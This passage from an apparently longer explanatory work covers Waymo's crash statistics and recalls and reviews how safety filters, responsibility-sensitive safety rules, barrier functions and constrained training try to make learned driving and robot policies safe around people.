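The counts in the top three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo gives. With only three serious crashes, the rate is uncertain, and the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time.

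Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, based on 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. In Waymo's summary, injury crashes fell by 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 96% at junctions. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* also reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries. The newer figures include those miles, so they are not a separate test, but about four-fifths of the distance is new and the reductions have persisted.

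Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Unexpected waiting would be likely to cause such crashes, as it probably did with the anchored policies in simulation. A rear-end crash usually involves one car that hits and one that gets hit, and the human figure of 169 counts both, so about 85 of those would be cars hit from behind. If other drivers ran into Waymo's cars in nearly all of the 88 cases, Waymo's cars were hit from behind about as often as human-driven cars and almost never hit the car ahead.

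The airbag figures fit this explanation. Front airbags mostly inflate in the car that drives into something. In crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, a human driver's own car has one go off about two-thirds of the time, compared with about a sixth of the time for a Waymo. On this reading, people find a Waymo about as easy to follow as a human driver.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The crash rates for human drivers come from police reports and state estimates of how far people drive. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the counties where its cars operate. They give more weight to the districts where the cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the researchers can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

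The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate also counts vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure for crashes would make the fleet look almost 80% more dangerous than it is.

Waymo also has to allow for crashes that never reach the police. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires operators of driverless cars to report even minor contacts, but it estimates that human drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries accordingly. Without this adjustment, the human total would drop from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't include this correction.

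The choice of city matters more. Waymo's cars have slightly more injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles (0.86) than in San Francisco (0.67). But the human benchmark is 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo's rate is 65% lower than the benchmark in Los Angeles and 90% lower in San Francisco. Most of the difference between those percentages comes from the difference between the human benchmarks.

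### What critics dispute

Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare (Quartz, 2026). Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo chose the methods itself, but outsiders can repeat the calculation because Waymo takes the crash counts from reports to the regulator and publishes the data.

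The average driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat, but Waymo can't calculate the crash rate of such drivers because it has no good estimate of how many miles they drive. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested whether newer cars explain the difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The age of the cars explains very little, though the comparison doesn't measure the effect of alcohol or distraction.

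Waymo's cars sometimes drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. This probably has only a small effect on the injury figures, since airbags inflate in an empty car too and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

A more important gap for coordination is that the comparison counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo vehicle. If a Waymo stops in an odd place and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count. The human benchmark has the same gap, because police data leave out vehicles that nothing touched. But if driverless cars disturb the traffic around them more than human drivers do, the comparison could miss the resulting harm.

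These results apply only to Waymo. Every operator of driverless cars in the United States must report its crashes, but a crash rate can be calculated only if the company also discloses its miles driven. David Zuby, chief research officer at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised Waymo for publishing both crashes and mileage and hoped other companies would do the same. Fleets also drive in different places, so ranking them fairly would require a separate human benchmark for each.

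### School buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must wait, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but set off again too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed for a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Features in Waymo's software keep the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on to make room.

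The software had treated the bus as a vehicle that was trying to leave and couldn't, when the bus driver had stopped on purpose to hold everyone else back. As a result, a feature meant to make the car courteous caused it to break one of the strictest conventions on the road. The same kind of mistake about who is waiting for whom can occur between two cars on the narrow street.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The update gives staying still for a school bus priority over making room for it. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

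The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district counted 20 by 5 December, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district listed at least five after Waymo told it about a software fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

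Waymo cars may pass stopped school buses for more than one reason. NHTSA describes a case from its first investigation in which a Waymo approached from a side street on the bus's right. It drove across the front of the bus near children who were getting off, then turned left around the bus and passed the stop arm on the far side. An update meant to keep cars from setting off too early would not necessarily help a car that arrives from an angle where the bus hides the arm.

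Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before deciding on the recall. The number of violations alone doesn't show whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than people, because that also depends on how many stopped buses the cars meet.

In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists one injury and no deaths. The incident is presumably one of the seven pedestrian crashes in the table above. Unlike the school-bus violations, it was a collision, so it counts toward the crash rate.

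### Closed freeway lanes

Work crews close a freeway lane with signs and a line of cones, and drivers know not to drive between the cones even where a car would fit. Waymo's cars broke this convention repeatedly in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the source for the April and May incidents in the table, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) is the source for the later ones.

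| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and began to resume on 25 June |
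| 1 October to 6 November | Eight, in closed lanes | – |
| 9 November | Three more, in closed lanes | California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November |

Waymo said the spring incidents happened because its software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update was supposed to correct both faults and to slow a car down when it might be in a construction zone. The incidents in October and November show that the update did not fully solve the problem.

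California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the department said that workers and equipment were in the closed lanes and that earlier corrective action had not prevented new incidents. It wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every area that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It filed a further recall on 19 November but was still working on a remedy, so for now the cars stay off freeways.

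Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that no one was hurt in the closed lanes and that Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". But the table lists 24 of them in seven months, and they were clustered, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Cars with the same software are likely to interpret the same cones in the same way, so when one misreads them and enters a closed lane, the next to arrive may well do the same. Human drivers make such mistakes more independently. Copies of a single policy showed a similar weakness in the drone races, where they all chose the same line and collided at the first gate.

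The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, though reports disagree on the number. Rivers gives this figure for both November recalls, and the Chinese news outlet 界面 takes it from NHTSA's recall notice on hand signals in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving robots, repeats a press figure of 3,871, which is the number for the June recall over construction zones, as the filing with NHTSA confirms. An unrelated recall in May, over flooded roads, covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

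### Police and fire crews

On 6 November a Waymo tried to overtake a moving police roadblock on Interstate 280 near San Francisco. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it, giving crews time to clear debris or an accident further on. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

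Many drivers have never heard of a traffic break, in which a patrol car swerves across the road with flashing lights to slow the traffic behind it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by the first one but slowing down and staying behind the patrol car anyway, because it seemed obvious that the officer wanted this. This is an everyday example of zero-shot coordination, because the driver has to work out an unfamiliar convention the first time it comes up. A car can learn traffic breaks as a special case, but police and road crews will keep improvising signals that it hasn't learned.

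The other November recall concerned how Waymos respond to officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo would stop when an officer told it to, but might not stay stopped. Claims Journal links the recall to a collision after a Waymo followed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view.

A human driver knows that an instruction to stop still applies when a passing truck hides the person who gave it. For a machine this is a problem of partial observation, because the latest view of the road no longer contains the information it needs. A policy without memory, such as Gigaflow's, could not tell this junction from one that no officer had closed. Waymo's software may have memory, but a system with memory can also discard an instruction too soon. The recall covered software older than an update of 17 September. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, which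 is too recent to know whether the problem is gone.

In July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency said such scenes are not rare exceptions and called the failure to handle them a functional insufficiency.

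The letter gives no counts and names no company, so readers can't tell from it how often this happens or which fleets do better. But it does indicate that the regulator considered the problem wider than a single fault that a software update could fix. Waymo's June update included better responses to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, yet the attempt to pass the traffic break came more than four months later.

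Crash rates are an incomplete measure of safety. A driverless car that blocks an ambulance may harm a patient several streets away by delaying their care, and that harm would not be counted in crash rates.

### Cars that get stuck

In December 2025, three Waymos got stuck in a San Francisco dead end after a low-speed contact. The jam also had little effect on the crash comparison, because such a contact is reportable but doesn't count as an injury crash. It shows that driverless cars from one fleet can block each other, but it is weak evidence about how well they negotiate because it began with a contact.

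Later that month, on 20 December, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo vehicles stalled in the street. When traffic lights fail, drivers have to take turns, and Hogan describes them nodding or waving to do so. A car that relies on traffic lights to determine who goes first needs another way to decide. Waymo's cars can contact a remote assistant when a situation is unclear, but a power cut may put many cars in that position at once. A car could also stop because the traffic ahead is blocked, so the stalled cars alone don't show that the software failed to follow a driving convention, or which software change would have prevented the problem.

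On 17 November 2026 a Waymo got stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego while the crossing gates were down and the warning lights were flashing. It reversed through a gate to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, and no train hit it. Breaking the gate was better than staying on the tracks, but the convention that drivers wait before a crossing until there is room on the far side should have kept the car out of danger.

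### What operators disclose about training

None of this evidence shows whether multi-agent training has made cars in service safer. Waymo's crash comparison and recall filings describe what the cars did, not how the company trained them. The school-bus filing mentions a method for predicting what other road users intend, but engineers can build such a predictor from recorded traffic, by training several agents together, or both. Waymo also counts simulated miles as part of its cars' experience, but the other road users in those simulations could be replayed drivers, hand-written models or learning agents.

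Nobody can therefore tell whether multi-agent training contributed to the 95% reduction in serious crashes or to the problems with school buses and closed lanes. Xiaomi, by contrast, described the training behind its trial but published no crash rate.

The failures suggest that some kinds of self-play would leave out important parts of driving among people. A copy of a driving policy never raises a hand to stop traffic or puts out a row of cones, so another trillion steps in Gigaflow would not teach a car what a police officer's gesture means. TerraZero's simulated construction zones cover some of what is missing, but someone still has to decide which human signals to simulate and how people behave when they give them.

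Waymo's comparison pools crashes from all its software releases, so even a full description of the training would not show what it contributed. Splitting the crashes by release would leave too few serious ones to compare. Missed signals may be more useful. Within weeks, Waymo traced the early starts at school buses to a single release, using incidents that caused no crashes. If operators published the date when a new kind of training entered their software, along with dated counts of missed signals and standoffs, outside researchers could check whether the counts changed after that date.

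## Can safe behaviour be guaranteed when the other party is a person?

Engineers can guarantee that a machine will obey a fixed safety rule, but a rule about people prevents harm only while they behave as the engineers assumed. Assuming more about people lets the machine move faster but weakens the guarantee. Engineers accept this trade-off because a reward alone does little to prevent very rare crashes.

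### Why reward is weak against rare crashes

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, illustrate the argument with overtaking. An attempt scores between −1 and 1 if it ends safely and −r if it ends in a crash. If a share p of attempts end in a crash, crashes lower the average score by about pr. When pr is small, training favours a reckless policy that completes a few more overtakes.

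Suppose a bold policy earns 1 point for every attempt but crashes once in a million. A cautious policy never crashes, but it gives up on 5% of attempts and earns nothing for them, so it averages 0.95 points per attempt. The bold policy scores higher unless the crash penalty, r, is at least 50,000 points. To be sure of holding crashes to a rate p, the designer needs a penalty well above 1/p. Limiting crashes to one in a billion attempts therefore requires a penalty of more than a billion points.

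Large penalties for rare crashes make the learning signal very noisy, because the variance of the score grows roughly as pr², where p is the probability of a crash and r is the size of the penalty. With a crash rate of one in a million and a penalty of a million points, the standard deviation is 1,000 points, while the scores of safe attempts differ by at most 2. Estimating the average score to within a tenth of a point takes about 100 million attempts. The learner needs about 1/p attempts, on average, to experience one crash, which is a million in this example.

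Cheap simulation has weakened part of this argument. A billion hours of simulated driving would total roughly $100,000 at Gigaflow's cost per hour. Designers can also make rare events common. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by the self-driving truck company PlusAI, describes telling 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same moment. When conflicts are that frequent, a moderate penalty is enough.

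Running a simulator for more hours does not make its simulated people more realistic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a simulator can be accurate for one driving policy and misleading for the next. The new policy may occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator will not include that confusion.

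### Learned preferences, fixed limits

The 2016 paper takes safety out of the learning by splitting the policy into two parts. The learned part chooses what the paper calls Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle specifying whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The second part, which is not learned, turns the Desires into a path for the next second. For example, "give way" means reaching the crossing point at least half a second after the other car. Whatever the Desires, this part rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position.

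Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and many have to cross to the other. The learned part first imitated human drivers, then trained by self-play, in which two groups of simulated cars took turns learning over ten rounds. The researchers present this as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment, and give no crash rate.

On the narrow street, the learned part of this design would choose whether to go or wait, and the fixed part would only have to prevent a collision. But the fixed part checks the car's path against a prediction of the other driver's path, so a path that passes the check can still end in a crash if the driver does something else.

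### Responsibility-sensitive safety

In a 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, replaced the prediction with a worst-case assumption. Their method, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

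For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. After that it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking that it has to expect from the car in front.

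In an example where two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.5 seconds before it responds to the front car braking. It covers 10.25 metres in that time and reaches 21 metres per second. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres, so the gap between them must be at least 40.4 metres. The table shows how the required gap changes with the assumptions, and how many five-metre cars a lane could carry at that spacing.

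| Hardest braking by the car in front | Braking by the car behind | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 13 m | 4,000 |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 40 m | 1,600 |
| Stops instantly | 8 m/s² | 38 m | 1,700 |
| Stops instantly | 4 m/s² | 65 m | 1,000 |

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake, after its response time, until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must remain stopped. A car that always does this will not run into the one in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of this for cars travelling one behind the other.

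The guarantee fails if the driver in front violates its assumptions. Suppose a car keeps the 13-metre gap, which assumes the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but that car brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary car at about 32 km/h. The car in front would stop even faster if it ran into a broken-down truck. The designer can allow for faster stops by raising B, the assumed maximum braking, but this requires a longer gap, and the car has to drop back each time another driver moves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose these values, because the values determine what one road user may assume about another.

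RSS distances are deliberately cautious. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenes, also calculates the physical limit when every vehicle reacts instantly and brakes as hard as it can. At that limit, two identical cars travelling at the same speed need no gap. A crash may therefore still be avoidable when a car breaches the RSS distance.

For two cars facing each other, RSS requires a gap in which both can stop. If each drives at 8 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before and braking of 4 m/s², they need about 29 metres. Two cars that obeyed this rule would not crash on the narrow street, but the rule gives neither a reason to pull in.

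### Blame and harm

*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) states the RSS theorem that whoever follows the policy won't be held responsible for an accident. RSS does not guarantee that a car will never crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. The paper adds that once delays are taken into account, an accident may not have an obvious moment at which blame begins.

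RSS does more than help a car escape blame, because its duty to evade requires the car to swerve or brake when another driver breaks the rules, if it can do so without endangering anyone else. But a designer who measures success by blame can still miss harm, since a rear-end crash can injure people even when the car in front followed the rules. Anchoring a policy to half an hour of human driving, for instance, cut its at-fault collisions in replayed traffic but raised the rate of its other collisions.

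*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes that RSS can also misassign responsibility when a vehicle departs from its prescribed response and the departure helps other road users.

### Filters around a learned policy

A rule such as RSS can serve as the basis of a safety filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual parts of such a filter: a monitor that measures the remaining safety margin, a fallback policy such as braking, and a mechanism for intervening. Some filters limit the policy to a list of approved actions. Others switch to the fallback, which can mean sudden full braking, and others find the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed.

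*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal safety filter need not make a machine perform worse, though people often assume that filtering does. This filter intervenes only when an action would take the machine out of the largest set of situations in which it can stay safe indefinitely. A policy that uses the filter both during and after training can achieve as much long-run reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule.

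Their proof assumes that the world always responds to a given action in the same way, apart from chance. Other learning agents don't meet that condition, and neither do people, who get used to a machine and start to treat it differently.

The experiments used a simulated car among fixed pillars and walls. One filter checked each action by simulating it and then the fallback, to see whether the car could still stop safely. In five training runs on each of two tasks, the filter allowed no violations, and the final rewards matched or beat those of unfiltered training. Stopping is a good fallback among fixed obstacles, but it was not a good one for the Waymo on the trolley tracks in San Diego.

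### Barrier functions for several vehicles

A control barrier function is a number h that measures how much margin is left. It is positive when the vehicle is safe and reaches zero at the limit. The filter accepts an action only if

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

With α at 0.5 per second, a vehicle 10 metres from the limit may approach it at up to 5 metres per second, and a vehicle 2 metres away at up to 1 metre per second. If the policy's action breaks this condition, the filter searches for the closest action that satisfies it.

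This can fail when braking is limited. If α is 1 per second and h is the distance to a stationary obstacle, the condition permits a speed of 20 metres per second at a distance of 20 metres. Continuing to satisfy it then requires braking at 20 m/s². If the car can brake at only 8 m/s², the filter has no acceptable action left, because it looked only one step ahead. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) makes the related criticism that methods focused on immediate limits may miss the best time to intervene.

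Other vehicles add a further difficulty. Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh (2020) point out in *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* that a spot may be safe for one drone but unsafe for two. A filter therefore needs a condition for every pair of vehicles, or 190 conditions for 20 vehicles, and each condition depends on what both vehicles do. The usual remedy is to give each vehicle half of the duty to keep the pair apart. Zhu's team instead had an agent learn models of the others from their behaviour and avoid actions with a high joint risk. This made dangerous combinations less likely but did not rule them out.

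*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) addresses both the short look-ahead and the shared duty. Its filter simulates every vehicle braking to a standstill along its route and uses the smallest margin at any moment during the braking as h. The filter allows an action only if this emergency stop would still be possible afterwards, so it always has an acceptable action available. Each vehicle computes its own controls from one radio broadcast per step.

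Xu and colleagues put the filter around a policy from multi-agent training and tested it on simulated versions of a real roundabout and a real junction. It prevented every collision that occurred with the unfiltered policies. With existing filters, vehicles either collided, lost their safety guarantee or resorted to full braking far more often. Xu and colleagues also report no collisions in a test using recorded roundabout traffic, with 1,264 human-driven vehicles and 115 km of driving, and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

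But the proof requires all the automated vehicles to cooperate and to share their positions and routes without delay. People don't broadcast their routes, and a driver who swerves instead of braking leaves the path assumed by the filter. Without the proof, the result with recorded traffic is only statistical evidence, and 115 km without a collision is compatible with a true rate of about one collision every 40 km.

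Conditions can also contradict each other. A car with a fast driver behind it and a braking driver in front might have to speed up for one and slow down for the other. RSS avoids this by not requiring a car to speed up for the one behind it. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) combines multi-agent training and a reachability-based filter in separate layers to deal with such conflicts.

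### Reachability and the worst a person could do

Reachability analysis works backwards from collisions to find every situation in which no action by the machine can guarantee avoiding one, and keeps the machine out of those situations. If the calculation includes other road users, the engineer has to specify what they might do. The safest choice is to assume they might do anything physically possible.

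A pedestrian walking along the pavement at 1.5 metres per second, 1.5 metres from a car's path, could turn and be in front of the car after one second. If the car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, it has half a second left to brake. At 8 m/s² it can lose only 4 metres per second in that time, so it would have to drive at no more than 14 km/h to be certain of stopping before the pedestrian got there. A filter that assumes any pedestrian might step out would slow the car to that speed beside every busy pavement, and in a crowd it would recreate the freezing robot problem. If the filter instead assumes that people on the pavement usually stay there, the car can drive at a normal speed, but the guarantee no longer covers a child who runs into the road.

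The calculation also grows very quickly with the number of continuous quantities involved. Exact methods don't scale beyond about six, according to Oh and colleagues. The vehicle model Xu's team used has five per car, so two cars have ten, and a grid with 100 values for each would contain 10²⁰ cells.

Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the answer, which weakens the guarantee. *FAITH* (2026), which presents one such method, states that its theoretical result does not cover the controller that runs in practice, because the learned filter only approximates the ideal one. In Oh's tests, a filter that relied on a learned estimate also allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods did.

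Approximate filters can still work well on real machines. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a person tried to race a real car around an oval track while a filter corrected the steering and power. The filter did not intervene on the straights, but it slowed the car before the bends and kept it on the track. In a simulation of one bend using the driver's uncorrected inputs, the car left the track. However, the test involved no other road users, and the track's edges were fixed.

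### Constrained training, and what a filter hides

Another approach builds the limit into the training. The policy maximises its reward subject to a budget for harm:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r_t ] subject to E[ Σ c_t ] ≤ d

where c_t is a cost for unsafe events and d is the budget. A related version limits the probability of an unsafe event. Both save the designer from guessing the right penalty, since the algorithm can adjust the weight on safety until the policy stays within its budget. But if a crash costs 1 and d is 0.001, the policy may crash once in a thousand trips. In Oh's experiments, a well-known constrained method committed more violations during training than any other method on one task, and the second most on the other.

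When several agents learn together, each agent's safety violations also depend on what the others do. A fleet can stay within its limit on violations in training because its members have learned to avoid each other, then exceed that limit around others it hasn't trained with. Training all the agents behind a strict safety filter prevents crashes while they learn, but can leave them with a policy that can't avoid crashes on its own.

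Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured this effect in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They trained simulated robots with a common learning algorithm and a safety filter, then switched the filter off. The robots collided in 98% of episodes. During training, the filter had turned many dangerous actions into the same safe one, so the algorithm learned to overrate the dangerous actions. Training had also included hardly any near-collisions.

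Their remedy trains the policy only on the safe actions the robots actually carried out. It then generates artificial near-collisions and trains the policy on what the filter would have done in each. With only local sensing and no filter, the resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, while an earlier method collided in up to 44% of episodes in some scenes. Zero collisions in 1,800 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 600. A policy trained with three robots stayed collision-free with up to eight, and the team also flew up to five small drones together.

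All the robots shared one policy, so the results only show how copies of that policy behave around each other. The proof links collision risk to how closely the policy matches the filter, but only in situations covered by the artificial ones used in training. Someone still has to think of the strange things people do near robots before training can include them.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter for a drifting car made fewer corrections as training went on, and training with the filter converged sooner. A policy that rarely needs correction may still be unsafe without its filter, because the few remaining corrections may be the ones that prevent crashes.

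### When two filters block each other

Two cautious vehicles can block each other permanently. If two robots arrive together at a crossing with room for one, each robot's safety filter slows it as the margin shrinks, and both stop at the edge. Their policies keep issuing commands to go, but the filters override them. Every safety condition holds because the margin stops shrinking once neither robot is moving. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that barrier methods can guarantee safety without guaranteeing progress.

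Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, prevent deadlock by setting a preference for which robot in each pair yields. They prove that the robots can't all get stuck if every robot is set to move off when stationary and one has preference over all the others. In simulation, two robots started from rest, each 30 metres from a crossing, and the favoured one went first. When the favoured robot broke down 10 metres short of the centre, the other went instead, so the preference did not itself cause a deadlock. However, a single controller ran both robots and could set their preferences, which nobody can do for a human driver.

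Another method, described in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), uses a measure of risk to detect a developing deadlock, and only then switches on an extra condition that moves the robots apart.

Progress also depends on how a filter treats the other vehicles. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (Jankovic and Santillo, 2020) compared several designs in simulation. Controllers that considered only their own vehicle's actions made less progress than those that also accounted for other vehicles' actions. One design estimated what the other vehicles would do, corrected the estimate as it observed them, and did as well as a central controller with full communication. This seems the most promising approach for mixed traffic, because a vehicle can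 observe people's movements without knowing their plans.

A filter can also block a vehicle by modelling its shape too crudely. Many filters treat each vehicle as a disc. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide needs a disc 4.85 metres across, which is too wide for many streets that the car could easily drive along.

A filter also changes the game on the narrow street. Suppose both cars have perfect filters, so that if both go, they stop nose to nose and lose 1 point each instead of 100. Because the penalty is smaller, each car with no convention to follow now goes with probability 2/3 instead of 1/51, and standoffs fall from 96% of meetings to 56%. But human drivers may learn to push in ahead of a car that always stops, as they may with any car that yields too readily, and their safety then depends on the filter never failing.

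### A filter in a product

PlusAI says its truck software, SuperDrive, combines a learned planner with a separate safety layer called Guardrails. The company trains the software on more than 7 million miles of expert human driving and on traffic generated by self-play. The planner proposes several paths, Guardrails screens them with collision checks and other basic limits, and the truck takes the best path that passes.

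Choosing among several proposals disrupts the driving less than overruling a single one, because the second choice is often nearly as good as the first. But the screening is only useful if at least one proposal is safe. PlusAI does not say what the truck does when none of them passes, how often Guardrails rejects a path or what assumptions about other drivers it relies on. The company itself says that a learning system isn't a safety case on its own.

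Collision checks would also have missed many of the problems driverless cars have had in service. For example, when a Waymo drives between cones into an empty closed lane, no collision is imminent. A filter can prevent this only if its designers have written a rule about closed lanes and the car's sensors detect that the lane is closed.

### Robots that have to touch people

A household robot that only has to stay out of the way is easier to make safe than a car. Moving at half a metre per second, with a response time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², it stops in about 11 centimetres. A filter can allow for almost any movement by a person nearby, because someone who walks into a stationary robot will probably not come to much harm.

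Helping someone to dress rules out a minimum distance, since the robot has to make contact. The designer can apply the barrier idea to force instead, setting h = F − f, where f is the present force on the person and F the highest acceptable one. If the body gives way like a spring of stiffness k, pressing in at speed v raises the force by kv each second, so the filter must hold the speed to

v ≤ α(F − f)/k

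With illustrative values of 50 newtons for F, 5,000 newtons per metre for k and 10 per second for α, the robot may make first contact at up to 10 centimetres per second. Once the force reaches 40 newtons, it may press in at no more than 2 centimetres per second. Unlike the penalty that Clegg's team used in training, which levelled off as the robot pressed harder, this limit stops the robot from pressing any harder once the force reaches F.

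Limiting the force to F still requires assumptions about people, though different ones. The right value of F depends on the person, because pressure that one patient hardly notices may bruise another. Safety standards could supply a figure for each part of the body, but the robot would still have to know which part it was touching. The person also contributes to the force, and someone who jerks an arm back inside a tight sleeve can raise it above F while the robot is standing still.

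Stopping is not always a safe fallback. A robot that freezes while holding a taut sleeve keeps pulling on the arm, so it should let go of the cloth. A robot supporting someone halfway out of a chair has to keep bearing their weight and lower them back gently, rather than freeze or let go. This is a difficult skill, and if the robot has learned it by trial and error, the filter's guarantee is only as reliable as the learned skill.

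## How can a maker show, before release, that the machine coordinates safely?

Test driving alone can't show that a self-driving car coordinates safely, because the worst failures are too rare to turn up in any feasible trial. Makers therefore also use simulation, sometimes with simulated road users that learn to create difficult situations for the car. The value of the results depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. A narrower claim, such as that a car gives way at pedestrian crossings, is much easier to check on real streets.

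### The arithmetic of road testing

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal crash in every mile. Its probability of covering n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Once the maker has driven so far that a car with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F. This takes

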